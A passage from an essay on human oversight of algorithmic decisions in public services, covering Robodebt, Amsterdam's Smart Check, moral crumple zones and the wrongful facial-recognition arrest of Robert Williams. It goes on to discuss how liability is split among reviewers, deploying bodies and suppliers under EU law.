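He also argues that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. This is right when the output is meant to settle the case, but too strict when it is only used to choose whom to look at first, because even the benefit office's unreliable flags are useful for that.

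Human review cannot resolve the second objection, however it is designed, because reviewers look at single cases and the fault may lie in the decision to use the system. Robodebt's staff could have checked every calculation perfectly and still sent out unlawful debts. A capable reviewer might even make the problem worse, since managers could cite her record to defend the scheme.

### When approval becomes a formality

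Institutional oversight depends on people, who can also approve whatever a computer or an agency puts before them. A committee that receives a 200-page technical report from the agency that wants the system is in much the same position as a caseworker with a high-confidence score and a full queue of cases.

HMRC dropped the employment check before it asked the board to approve wider use. The pilot would probably still have looked convincing in a published justification, and members of the public reading the same papers would have reviewed a safeguard that no longer existed.

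Another weakness of democratic approval is that the people who bear the errors are often few, poor or unpopular, and rarely have time to answer a consultation. An elected government introduced Robodebt, and a majority might well have approved it. Public approval can therefore add to individual rights and courts but not replace them. It also takes time, during which the existing process continues to make its own mistakes.

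Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check is more encouraging. The city listened to benefit recipients' objections and dropped the project when the pilot's results disappointed. This worked because the city measured the results and was prepared to stop. The same would be more likely to happen elsewhere if approval covered only a specific version of a system, had an expiry date, and set a numerical limit at which use must end.

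### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Elish describes accidents in automated systems where the person nearest to the failure takes the blame, despite having little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated that it was closed, because the light registered only the signal sent to the valve. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. The operators had made some, but the control room's designers had given them misleading information.

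The same thing happened after Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 because of a wrong facial recognition match. Green recounts that all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had put it into use. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

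Under this idea, the person nearest the error can still be at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. But crash investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of its drivers, and people who watch a mostly reliable machine for hours predictably stop paying attention. In assigning blame, it is useful to ask how much each party could have done to prevent the error.

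A law that requires human review can create a moral crumple zone. If a caseworker has eight minutes for a file that needs 20, and the statute names her as the decision maker, she is formally responsible for errors that her employer's staffing made likely.

### The reviewer, the deployer and the supplier

Responsibility does most good where it falls on someone able to prevent the error.

| Who answers | What they control | What goes wrong if they answer alone |
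|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One decision, within the time allowed | Staff protect themselves by following the output |
| Deploying body | The purpose, threshold, staffing, default action and appeals | It may not be able to inspect the model it bought |
| Supplier | The data, model, interface and warnings | It cannot control how customers use the output |

It makes sense to hold reviewers accountable for errors they could have avoided, such as ignoring a payslip in front of them. Blaming them for other errors is likely to make review worse by discouraging them from overriding the algorithm.

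The deploying body should usually be the first to answer to the person harmed, because it chose to use the system, knows whom the decisions affected, and can reverse them. If it lowers the threshold for a fraud flag and wrongly flags twice as many people, the extra errors result from its decision, since the supplier's model has not changed. The GDPR broadly follows this logic by placing its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

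Sometimes only the supplier could have prevented the error. If a supplier knows that its software loses transactions and tells nobody, as in the dispute over Horizon, even a careful customer might not notice. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for a system's design, and the SCHUFA ruling can make a seller of scores answerable for the decision itself. Compensation is harder to obtain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. It does not cover a wrongly refused benefit or a lost job. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

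A claimant should not have to find out whether the model, the threshold or the staffing caused the mistake. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, when several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing, the person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that organisation can then recover the others' shares. An organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which puts the burden on those who hold the records. The courts that presumed Horizon was working put the burden on the sub-postmasters instead. Article 82 does not cover every error, because it requires a breach of the GDPR, and a lawful system can still produce a wrong result.

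Fines are also less effective against public bodies. The GDPR and the AI Act both let member states decide whether to fine their own authorities, and taxpayers bear the cost of any fine. A duty to repay everyone affected, with a named senior official who must report on it publicly, is likely to have more influence than a fine on how a benefit office sets its threshold.
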